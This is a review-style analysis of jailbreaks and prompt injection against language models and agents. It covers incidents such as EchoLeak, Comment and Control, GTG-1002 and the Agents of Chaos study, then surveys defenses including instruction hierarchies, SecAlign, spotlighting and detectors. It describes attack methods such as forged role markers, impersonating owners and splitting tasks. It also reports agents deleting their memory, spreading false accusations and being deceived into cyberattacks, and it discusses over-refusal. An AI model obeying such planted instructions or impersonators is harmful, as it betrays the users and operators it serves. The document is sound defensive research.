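*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and tested them on six models with questions from 13 forbidden areas. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Those five were the most effective in the collection, so their success rate is a poor guide to how well a typical prompt works.

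In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people with varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks, and participants often succeeded regardless of their experience with language models.

Claude v1.3's refusals in 2023 suggested that developers had responded at least partly with more training. Evidence about current models is thinner. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refused more than 14 variations of an attack combining role-play with fake authority tags. An unaltered DAN prompt would probably also fail on a leading model today, since developers have had more than three years to train against it. But this doesn't apply to persona prompts in general, which often worked on the open models Lu and colleagues tested.

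### Planted instructions in working products, 2024–2026

The next cases are prompt injections in released products. Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen such incidents that became public between 2024 and 2026. The incidents described here were demonstrations by security researchers, so they show that the attacks were possible, not that criminals had used them.

In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed that planted text could make Slack's AI assistant leak data from private channels. The text combined an instruction, phrased as a statement, with a fake error message. In June 2025, Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. It used a pretext and an instruction worded to get past a filter. Two months later, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a plain instruction in a source-code comment could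 lead GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code.

One attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser exploited an error in the software around the model. In October 2025, the firm NeuralTrust reported that text resembling a web address could fail the browser's check for valid addresses, and that the browser then passed the text to the model as the user's own prompt. The model had no forged marker to detect, because the browser itself had wrongly attributed the text to the user.

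The incident closest to the laboratory work on role confusion involved OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant with access to files, messages and a command line. In February 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer described a web page that imitated the agent's control markers. The page contained a forged user message and forged agent reasoning, together telling the agent to run a command. The command ran a script that planted persistent instructions.

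In April 2026, Guan, Liu and Zhong published an attack called "Comment and Control", which affected coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In one version, the attacker wrote a comment with a fake heading for trusted content and claimed that the agent was in a safe environment. Another version got past three of GitHub Copilot's defenses and stole the agent's access token. The researchers reported their findings to Anthropic and GitHub through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

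Damianakis and Psounis found instruction manipulation in all thirteen incidents. Structural spoofing, which includes forged role markers, appeared in five, or six if documented variants count. Scenario framing, social engineering and output coercion each appeared in two, and obfuscation in one, or two with variants. No incident needed more than three of the six classes.

At most one of the thirteen incidents assigned the model a new identity. Identity override belongs to the scenario framing class, which contains only two of the incidents. One of those, Comment and Control, used a claim about the agent's environment and did not give the agent a new identity.

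That count is weak evidence of how often attackers use personas. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their set is small and biased toward systems connected to tools. Researchers have good reason to look for flaws in those systems, because an injection that steals a file is easy to demonstrate and matters to the company that sells the product. A user who gets a chatbot to swear by giving it a persona is unlikely to file a security report. The taxonomy also leaves out jailbreaks that aren't injections, including many uses of DAN.

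Damianakis and Psounis point out that in many incidents, the main trick was getting the text to the model without a person noticing it. This may have been harder than wording the text. One attack on Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's files, hid its instruction in a document in tiny white type. An attack on GitHub Copilot used a comment that the page doesn't display. The classification leaves out these delivery methods, so it can't show where attackers spent most of their effort.

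Planted instructions also appear outside researchers' demonstrations. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither figure measures how many of these texts reached an agent or worked.

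### GTG-1002, September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, ran the operation. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

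The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to a break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in between, peaking at several operations per second.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse this work. Anthropic says role-play was the key to getting past that training. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that they were using it for defensive testing. They had groups of Claude instances work as penetration testers, who normally attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does.

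Most of this deception was about people and purposes. The operators lied about who employed them and falsely claimed that the work was defensive testing. Both lies count as social engineering under the PIAtlas rules. The tester's role does concern the model, but it is an ordinary job that Claude could legitimately do for someone else, unlike the role of an AI without rules. Anthropic also mentions "established personas" but doesn't specify whether these were for Claude or for the operators.

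In addition to the cover story, the attackers used software that divided each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to separate instances of Claude without access to the wider plan. Anthropic doesn't report whether either technique would have worked alone. Calling GTG-1002 a persona jailbreak therefore overstates the evidence for the persona's role.

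The deception worked long enough for the campaign to start, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Claude's output was also unreliable. It sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check the results. Anthropic published none of the prompts and named none of the victims, so outsiders have little they can use to check its account. The company could see only what happened on Claude, so its view that other leading models are probably misused in similar ways is an inference.

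### Agents of Chaos, February 2026

Shapira and colleagues studied false identities under more open conditions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents running on OpenClaw and tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the group chat service Discord, and files that served as its memory. Each also had an owner, a person with authority over it. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

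The agents' names, personalities and operating instructions were in text files that the software inserted into the model's context at every turn. The agents could edit these files, so anyone who could get an agent to change them could change its identity for later conversations.

Five of the study's numbered cases bear on identity or authority:

| Case | What the researcher did | Whose identity was false | What the agent did |
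|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Took the owner's display name | A human's | Refused in one channel, obeyed in another |
| 10 | Changed the rules in a shared document | Nobody's | Obeyed |
| 11 | Posed as the owner and reported a false emergency | A human's | Spread the accusation by email |
| 12 | Sent fake system settings, authority tags and role-play | The model's, in the role-play | Refused |
| 15 | Emailed as the owner and called the owner's real accounts stolen | A human's | Refused |

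In case 8, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information. Ash refused and told him to go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash still refused, because Discord gives each account an ID that doesn't change with the display name.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions there. It accepted him as the owner, mostly because of the name and the tone of his messages. At his request, it began preparing to shut down and deleted the files that contained its memory, tool settings and character. He was also able to change the agent's name and give someone else administrative access.

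Like the woman who told the library's bot that she was the head librarian, this attacker began by lying about their own identity. The agent accepted the attacker as its owner, and because its owner had the authority to rewrite its identity, the attacker then replaced that as well. A defense that checked only for text assigning the model a new persona would have missed the first step, which made the rest possible.

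Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. They caution that this fix depends on the platform, and that agents working across several services may have no stable ID to check.

In Case 11, a researcher exploited the same weakness after the two weeks had ended. Posing as Chris, the researcher told Ash that a named person was threatening Chris and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and several study participants were asking about the message within minutes. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but failed because its account happened to be suspended.

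In case 10, a researcher persuaded Ash, without using a false identity, to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could keep editing it, and he added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. On another, it could send professional emails on request without asking permission.

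When the researcher reminded Ash to check the date against the constitution, Ash followed the new rules. It sent another agent a manipulative email intended to make that agent shut down, and it removed people from the server because they were on a list of banned members that the researcher had added. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

The rules for one holiday called for Ash to talk to some users like a pirate, but that changed only its manner. The attack worked by changing the rules Ash followed, while Ash's name and role stayed the same. It was an indirect injection through saved text, much like a planted note in an agent's memory, except that the attacker could rewrite the text at any time without contacting the agent again. Shapira and colleagues think presenting the rules as holidays made them less suspicious than direct commands would have been. They did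 not test this by giving Ash the same commands without the holidays.

The agent in case 12 did much better. Besides the role-play attempts, the researcher tried an encoded message in a fake system broadcast, instructions written in an image, and text that pretended to switch off the safety settings. The agent decoded the hidden message but declined to pass it on, and it dismissed the fake tags as ordinary text that gave the sender no authority. However, these attacks were fairly blatant. An inconspicuous change of display name succeeded in case 8, so such refusals are little evidence that an agent will resist more ordinary deceptions.

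In case 15, both agents also refused, but for a bad reason. The email claimed that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. The agents checked by messaging that account and accepted the reply that it belonged to the owner, although an impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, even though both relied on the same check.

Success rates can't be meaningfully compared across these cases. The agents in case 15 ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, but the attacks also differed, so the results don't show which model is safer. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one found the method that worked, and the team didn't record every failed attempt. The study was designed to find weaknesses, and one successful attack is enough to establish that a weakness exists.

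### Misuse in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some attackers used publicly available software to coordinate their agents.

Among these cases, the clearest injection by criminals was the work of a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020. The group planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, which caused it to reveal the credentials it held. These included keys that gave paid access to models from several AI companies. The group used the stolen keys to continue its attacks on the vendor and others, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

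The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed and the group never got into the company's own systems. Anthropic describes the effect of the planted text but not its wording, so it is unclear whether the text assigned a role, imitated a system message or gave an order.

Other people in the report dealt with Claude's refusals by describing the task differently, without needing to give Claude a new identity. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their politics. When Claude flagged this, he gave the criterion a neutral label and kept the scoring. An operator building an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude identified a document as political defamation.

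Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse. A broader Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concludes that high-risk users now stand out by how they orchestrate AI systems rather than by technical skill. By that measure, the software that divided up GTG-1002's work was probably a better warning sign than the story its operators told Claude.

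## Can training make a model hold its role and its order of authority?

In many documented cases, a model obeyed text from someone who had no right to instruct it. The agent Ash, for example, deleted its own memory for a stranger using its owner's name. Developers can train a model on examples that show whose instructions to follow, or reward it for ignoring commands in outside text. Such training makes many attacks fail, but it is less clear what the model learns from it.

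### Examples with conflicting instructions

Most of this work builds on *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). In it, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results.

In some of their examples, the instructions are compatible. A language model writes a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts. The researchers assign the parts to different ranks and train the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. In other examples, the instructions conflict, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

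Several of the conflicts are identity overrides. In one, the operator asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is a statement that the model is now a greeting bot. The correct answer lists the verbs in that statement. If ignoring the override leaves no task to do, as when a user only tells the model to become DAN, the model learns to refuse.

Wallace and colleagues compared the hierarchy-trained model with one that had the same training minus the hierarchy examples. The hierarchy-trained model was more robust on all the main safety tests, by up to 63%, and its scores on general abilities were comparable. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without the training, helped much less. In one test, the operator told the model to act as a talkative monkey interested only in sport climbing. A user then claimed that those instructions had expired and that the model now guarded an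 important system. The comparison model printed the phrase the user wanted, while the hierarchy-trained model replied that it just wanted to talk about climbing.

Resistance to jailbreaks also rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had internalized the hierarchy. But they put the test jailbreaks in the system message, the highest rank, so a model that only applied the ranking would have had reason to obey them. The model may instead have learned to distrust certain wording, which is useful but has little to do with rank.

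### Simple tasks and a persistent attacker

OpenAI's later work treats the order of authority as a rule about which responses are acceptable. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses and go down the ranks. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that the *i*-th source would accept, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

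The library's system prompt, for example, limits its bot to answers about library services. If a visitor asks for a reply in Spanish, that narrows the set to Spanish answers about library services. A request for a bakery advertisement falls outside the set, so the bot ignores it. The rule also permits harmless role-play, since the bot can talk like an owl as long as some owl-like answer obeys every higher-ranked instruction.

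Guo and colleagues train with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. If another language model does the scoring, the trained model can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, so Guo and colleagues chose tasks that a short program can grade, such as never revealing a PIN or always including the word "kiwi". Because the tasks are easy, a failure usually means that the model mishandled the conflict between instructions.

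The conflicting messages come from an attacker model without safety guardrails. It tests each message on the current version of the model in training and revises it based on the grade, so the attacks get harder as that model improves.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The benefit extended beyond the training tasks. With a written safety policy in the system prompt, the share of unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, even though the researchers had excluded jailbreaks from training because a program can't grade them objectively. People who could keep revising their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before the training.

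However, performance on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%, and the model's user preference score fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) takes a related approach. It prompts the model to reason about how the system and user instructions relate before answering, and it also uses automatic grading. Guo and colleagues argue that its tasks are harder for reasons unrelated to which instruction has priority, that its attacks are fixed and weaker, and that the method is more likely to make models refuse too much.

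### A preference for the right answer

A catalogue record should never give the library's bot orders, so for records the bot doesn't need a full ranking. It only needs to distinguish instructions from data. *StruQ* (2024) puts the two in separate channels. A front-end program assembles them into a structured query, and training teaches the model to answer queries in that format. Some training examples contain a planted command in the data. If *x* is such an input and *y*ᵥᵥ is the answer to the legitimate instruction, the training minimizes

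−log *p*(*y*ᵥᵥ | *x*)

which makes the right answer as probable as possible.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that a model must also be trained not to answer the planted command. A model can write so many different answers that making the right one more probable barely affects the others. SecAlign therefore shows the model both the right answer and the answer to the planted command, and trains it to prefer the right one.

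The examples need no human labeling. The software takes an instruction from one entry in a public training set and plants it in the data of another entry. The set already contains an answer to each instruction, so the answer to the original instruction becomes the preferred one and the answer to the planted instruction becomes the rejected one. In a tenth of the examples, the planted instruction follows a fake answer with imitation delimiters, which serve as forged role markers.

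SecAlign uses an existing method called direct preference optimization, or DPO. Writing *y*ₗ for the answer to the planted command, it minimizes

−log σ( *β* log [π(*y*ᵥᵥ | *x*) / π₀(*y*ᵥᵥ | *x*)] − *β* log [π(*y*ₗ | *x*) / π₀(*y*ₗ | *x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β*, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how much a change in the probabilities counts. The loss falls when the probability of the right answer increases, relative to its starting value, by more than that of the wrong one. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the right answer becomes ten times as likely and the wrong one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49.

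The added term made attacks much less successful. The strongest attacks tested, which used optimized strings, succeeded against Llama 3 8B 97% of the time with no defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. The main test was narrow, though, because the planted command was always to print the same word.

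### An agent that ignored its user

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to a larger model, tested it as an agent, and found a serious flaw. They measured the following results on Llama 3.3 70B.

| | No defense | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Successful attacks in office tasks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
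| Web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Successful attacks with optimized strings | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect record against attacks in office tasks is little evidence of security, because the agent did almost nothing and so was hard to hijack. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted command at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's request. When a user asked one model with this flaw to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

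Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted commands at the beginning of the data. With everything else equal, this raised the share of office tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. The method also uses example answers that the model itself generated before the training, so that it doesn't learn another model's writing style.

Oddly, the defended Llama model completed more office tasks than the undefended one. The researchers found that the training had removed two of the model's faults, including getting stuck in loops of tool calls, but they could not explain why. The three other models they tested this way lost one or two percentage points.

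Meta-SecAlign assumes an honest user, so it doesn't defend against a student who tells a library's chatbot that it is an AI with no rules. It also assumes that the software can separate trusted text from untrusted text.

Preference training can cover a longer order of authority too. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use five ranks, from the platform's rules at 0 to tool results at 4. They subtract an offset inside σ, so the model needs a wider margin between the two answers when the violation is worse:

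*δ* = 0.3 · (*j* − *i*) · (4 − *i*)

where *i* is the rank that the model should obey and *j* is the rank of the conflicting text. A tool result that contradicts the platform's rules gets an offset of 4.8, while one that contradicts the user gets 0.3.

With this offset, Llama 3.1 8B resolved 83.8% of conflicts correctly, compared with 81.4% for ordinary DPO and 24.5% before training. The 24.5% figure exaggerates the gain because the model had not yet been trained on the markers for the five ranks. Before training, it resolved 66.0% of the same conflicts correctly when they were presented as plain text.

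### Which personas should a model accept?

The developers' written rules allow a model to take on many personas. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the model should keep an operator's persona despite attempts by users or in outside text to replace it, and should follow the root rules in any persona. *Claude's Constitution* lets operators give Claude another name and personality, but not use a persona to make it abandon its principles. Anthropic compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same in every role. It also wants Claude to resist attempts to destabilize its sense of self through role-play or persistent pressure.

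A ban on all assigned identities would not work, because it would stop a model from serving as "the library's assistant," writing a convincing villain, or playing a historical figure for a class.

Evidence that models follow these rules on personas is mostly indirect. The monkey who stuck to climbing is a single example. Guo and colleagues report substantial gains against fake system messages that hand authority to the attacker, but their tests measure only whether an answer obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. A model could pass after losing its usual character, and staying in character wouldn't guarantee that it followed the rules. Lu and colleagues' persona jailbreaks are also inconclusive, because they tested three open models that neither company had trained on its rules. Activation capping acts on the character more directly, but it adjusts a model while it runs rather than training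 it.

### The price of refusing

Over-refusal means declining or ignoring a request that the model should have followed. Models can easily learn to over-refuse from these defenses, because a model that refuses everything also resists every attack.

Wallace and colleagues found that their trained model followed harmless instructions nearly as well as the comparison model on most tests but did worse on two. One consisted of innocent questions about the system message. The other put harmless requests inside known jailbreak templates, and the trained model refused more of those than the comparison model did. The researchers expected no noticeable loss in ordinary use because they had written both tests to target likely weaknesses.

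They also defined a conflict strictly. They counted a physics question to a car salesman bot as a conflict, and they trained the model never to follow instructions found during browsing or tool use. That rule would be wrong for a coding assistant that needs to follow a project's README file, and they list it among the things to refine.

Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly. Some of their training tasks are harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt says is not confidential. They trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without.

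| | With harmless lookalikes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to conflicting instructions | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Score on harmless requests (higher means fewer refusals) | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety on sensitive conversations | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness on sensitive conversations | 77.3% | 61.3% |

The lookalikes lowered robustness and safety by less than two points and prevented a large loss of helpfulness. A developer who looked only at the first and third rows would therefore choose the worse model. *HIPO* (2026) takes a similar precaution in its training set, where exactly half of the user requests conflict with the system prompt and half comply with it.

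Bolliger and Jäger's offset also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than ordinary DPO. Their model refused 5.7% of them with the offset and 12.0% with ordinary DPO, compared with 4.4% before training. On a public test, their trained models still refused some safe requests that contained alarming words.

None of these tests directly measures how often models refuse legitimate role-play. The closest they come is harmless requests placed in jailbreak templates, which are quite different from a request for bedtime stories in a pirate's voice. The training could therefore interfere with fiction and teaching more or less than these figures suggest.

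### Source or familiar wording?

The main objection to this approach is Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models mostly memorize known attacks. Besides their own measurements, they cite experiments in which moving an instruction from one role to another often did not change the output.

SecAlign was meant to teach a model to ignore commands in the data, but its training examples fitted the rule "ignore the last command" just as well. The model's scores against injections did not reveal this flaw.

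Bolliger and Jäger's results suggest the same. They removed every marker from their test conflicts, leaving only plain text, and the trained model still resolved 79.3% correctly. It must have inferred most of the ranking from what the instructions said. Platform rules, for instance, can often be recognized by their wording. They also trained a version on three ranks, with the top three of the original ranks merged into one. That version correctly resolved only 51.1% of conflicts between an operator's general instructions and its settings for a particular user, where the wording gives few clues to rank.

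Commercial models show a similar gap. Chen and colleagues' *Meta-SecAlign* reports that 0.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5, but 52.6% of those in SEP did, which tests whether a model separates instructions from data. A model that reliably tracked the source of text should do well on both. However, the two tests differ in other ways, and newer models may do better.

The trained models do learn more than a list of phrases. SecAlign stopped types of hand-written attack that were absent from its training. Meta-SecAlign's training put commands only at the beginning or end of the data, yet the defended 70B model also ignored commands scattered through news articles, where the attack success rate fell from 52.9% to zero. When researchers asked it to rephrase sentences that were commands, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, which suggests that it can read a command as data.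 The undefended model managed only 19.8% because it tended to carry the commands out. But the optimized strings still worked 47.1% of the time, so an attacker who searches for gaps can find them. Damianakis and Psounis describe all these methods as mitigations rather than fixes.

A more ambitious reply is to mark the source of each token inside the model. Instructional Segment Embeddings, a design that Bolliger and Jäger adopt from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, label every token and not just the start and end of a message. A token normally enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. The design adds a second list that depends only on the rank of the message:

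*E*(*t*) = *E*ₜₒₖₑₙ(*t*) + *E*ᵣₐₙₖ(*h*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ is the rank of token *t*. An attacker chooses the words and so controls the first term, but the software that assembles the conversation sets the second. Another design, by Zverev and colleagues, applies a rotation to the embeddings of data tokens.

In Bolliger and Jäger's experiment, the rank embeddings mainly prevented needless refusals. When they trained a version of their model without the embeddings, the share of conflicts it resolved correctly fell only from 71.9% to 67.7%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They think this version could detect that a prompt had several marked parts but couldn't connect each part to a rank, so it refused by default.

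This is promising, but the evidence comes from one small model and a single training run for each version, and the researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat the marks. The marks are only a signal, so later layers could still give more weight to style, as Ye and colleagues found in models with ordinary role markers. Applying their role probes to a model with rank embeddings would show whether the model still represents text in a user's style as user text when every token is marked as a tool result.

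Even a model that followed its labels perfectly would depend on the software to apply them correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a privileged label more powerful, because the model learns to give more weight to the text inside it. When OpenAI's Atlas browser mislabeled an attacker's text as the user's, better hierarchy training would have made the model more likely to obey that text.

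## What can the system around the model stop?

The software that labels text for a model can also defend the model. Between a visitor's question and the bot's reply, the library's software converts text into tokens, adds catalogue records, passes everything to the model, receives the output and carries out any action the output specifies. The library can put a defense at each of these points, but no single defense stops every kind of attack.

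| Defense | Identity override | Jailbreak template | Forged role marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe encoding of outside text | No effect | No effect on the wording | Blocks real reserved tokens, but not imitations in ordinary text |
| Marks on outside text | Helps if the override arrives in a document | Helps if the template arrives in a document | Helps if the attacker can't copy the mark |
| Detectors on incoming text | Catch familiar wording | Catch many known templates | Catch some imitations |
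| Classifiers on answers | Catch only the consequences | Catch only the consequences | Catch only the consequences |
| Limits on an agent's actions | Block only the consequences | Block only the consequences | Block only the consequences |

### Encoding outside text

Let *R* be the set of reserved tokens, which only the chat template should add to a conversation. The software runs all other text through an encoder that can't produce them:

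enc(*u*) ∩ *R* = ∅ for every text *u*

A programmer can confirm from the code, without running the model, that the encoder never turns outside text into reserved IDs. This guarantee covers attacks nobody has invented yet, and it causes no false alarms. A student who pastes in a page from a manual on chat templates still gets an answer, because the encoder keeps every character. The library must treat catalogue records and tool results the same way as text from the chat box, and it needs a separate check that the template file is genuine.

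The guarantee covers only token IDs. The visitor who made the head librarian's approval look like a system message used only ordinary text, so the model may still treat the line as a system message because of its style. The student's identity override didn't imitate a marker, so encoding doesn't stop it.

### Marking what came from outside

Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, marks outside text to show the model where it came from. The software can put delimiters around a catalogue record, insert an unusual symbol between its words, or convert it into a simple code that the model can read. The system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.

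Delimiters are the weakest way to mark untrusted text, because a publisher who guesses the closing delimiter can write it into the record and make the text after it look trusted. Putting a symbol between all the words leaves no single boundary to forge. Both methods depend on the model following an explanation in its prompt, whereas StruQ and SecAlign train the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted text.

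Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measured how much the layout of a prompt matters. They gave six open models four tasks and planted commands in the text to be processed. Each command told the model to output a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. They started with a plain prompt and added one element at a time. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Each figure is based on 500 attacks.

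| Prompt layout | Judging sentiment | Translation | Summaries | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 91.6% | 88.6% | 99.8% | 52.4% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 96.2% | 92.4% | 99.6% | 48.2% |
| Tags around the outside text | 68.6% | 71.8% | 98.0% | 16.0% |
| A cue for where the answer starts | 75.8% | 58.8% | 73.4% | 28.6% |
| The task repeated after the text | 5.0% | 37.4% | 26.8% | 10.0% |
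| A warning to ignore planted instructions | 0.2% | 38.0% | 6.2% | 3.6% |

Moving the instructions to the system message made little difference, as role confusion would predict. Tags helped with reading questions but hardly at all with summaries. Repeating the task after the outside text produced the largest drop in every column except reading questions, where tags produced a larger one. Translation remained the most vulnerable task, perhaps because a model that has to translate every sentence is more likely to act on one of them.

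Larger models benefited more from a careful layout. Qin and colleagues score each layout as one minus the average predicted probability that an attack succeeds. A model with 0.6 billion weights scored 0.42 with the plainest layout and 0.52 with the strongest, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.21 and 0.84. The larger model followed planted commands more readily with the plainest layout, but it also followed the warnings better.

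These gains may not hold against closer imitations of a model's format. Chang and colleagues found that repeated instructions and warnings largely failed against forged role markers. Marking also does little to stop the student's identity override, because he typed it into the chat himself and the bot can't ignore every instruction from a user.

### Detectors that read the message

Some detectors inspect a message before the model answers it, and others inspect the answer. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared 13 configurations of such tools, using nine kinds of attack on two older open models. GPT-4o graded the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got the highest score for harm. One of the nine kinds used 1,000 jailbreak prompts from a collection of prompts shared online, and it is the closest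 test here to the template from the forum.

These are results for detectors that read only the message, with Llama 3 8B as the model behind them:

| Detector | Shared prompts let through | Successful attacks, average of nine kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Perplexity Filter | 100% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard | 56.3% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard | 3.3% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 0.9% | 13.5% |

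Perplexity Filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It can catch meaningless optimized strings, but jailbreak templates are usually fluent, and all those tested got through the filter.

By contrast, Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, blocked all 1,000 templates. But it let through 94% of the attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and every harmful request written in Bengali. It seems to detect the template rather than the harmful request inside it, so it is useful against copied templates but much less useful against newly written attacks.

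Detectors that look for harmful requests can miss prompt injections. Wang and colleagues gave five of these detectors 203 injections, and 51% to 91% got through. The detectors continued to judge the text for safety rather than follow the injected instructions. A likely reason is that many injections contain nothing harmful in themselves. For example, the publisher's command to send readers to a bookshop is objectionable only because the publisher has no right to give it.

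False alarm rates also varied widely. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the worst detector blocked 22.1% of 1,000 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while Prompt Guard raised comparatively few false alarms. In Qin and colleagues' tests, Prompt Guard flagged 92% of clean inputs in the sentiment task and 4% in the reading task. A published rate may be a poor guide to the rate on an operator's own traffic, so operators need to measure it themselves.

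### Detectors that read the model

Qin and colleagues' own detector examines the model's attention, the weights with which each part of a model, called an attention head, draws on earlier tokens. For each head, it compares the attention on the operator's instructions, *S*ᵢₙₛ, with the attention on the outside text, *S*_data:

*ρ* = *S*ᵢₙₛ / (*S*ᵢₙₛ + *S*_data + *ε*)

The tiny number *ε* only prevents division by zero. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the instructions and 0.2 on a catalogue record, *ρ* is about 0.75. If a planted command reverses those amounts, *ρ* falls to about 0.25.

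Two linear probes use these ratios. One estimates whether the text contains an injection, and the other estimates whether the model will follow it. The software rejects the input only if both estimates are high. Many injections fail even when nothing blocks them. With the strongest prompt layout, all 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B in the sentiment task failed, yet the other detectors would have rejected 91% to 100% of those inputs, while the new detector rejected none. At the library, a visitor could therefore still find out whether a book is available even though its record contains a command that the bot would ignore.

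The injection probe detected injections almost perfectly, with false alarms on at most 0.7% of clean inputs. However, every hand-written attack ended with the same sentence forbidding any other output, so the probe may have succeeded partly by reacting to that sentence. Qin and colleagues report that a probe trained on one type of attack recognized all the others, but the shared ending makes this weaker evidence of generalization. None of the attacks tried to change what the model was or to obtain harmful content, so the results don't show how well the probe handles identity overrides.

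Attackers who can see the detector's scores can also optimize against them. In the hardest such test, the share of attacks that both fooled the model and got past the detector rose from 0.6% to 24%, although that figure comes from only 50 attacks on one model and task.

A detector of this kind needs access to the model's internals and may not transfer to another model. Wang and colleagues found that GradSafe, which examines the gradients a message produces in the model, let through 59.9% of the shared prompts on Llama 3 and 99.4% on Vicuna, the other model they tested.

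### Most alarms are false

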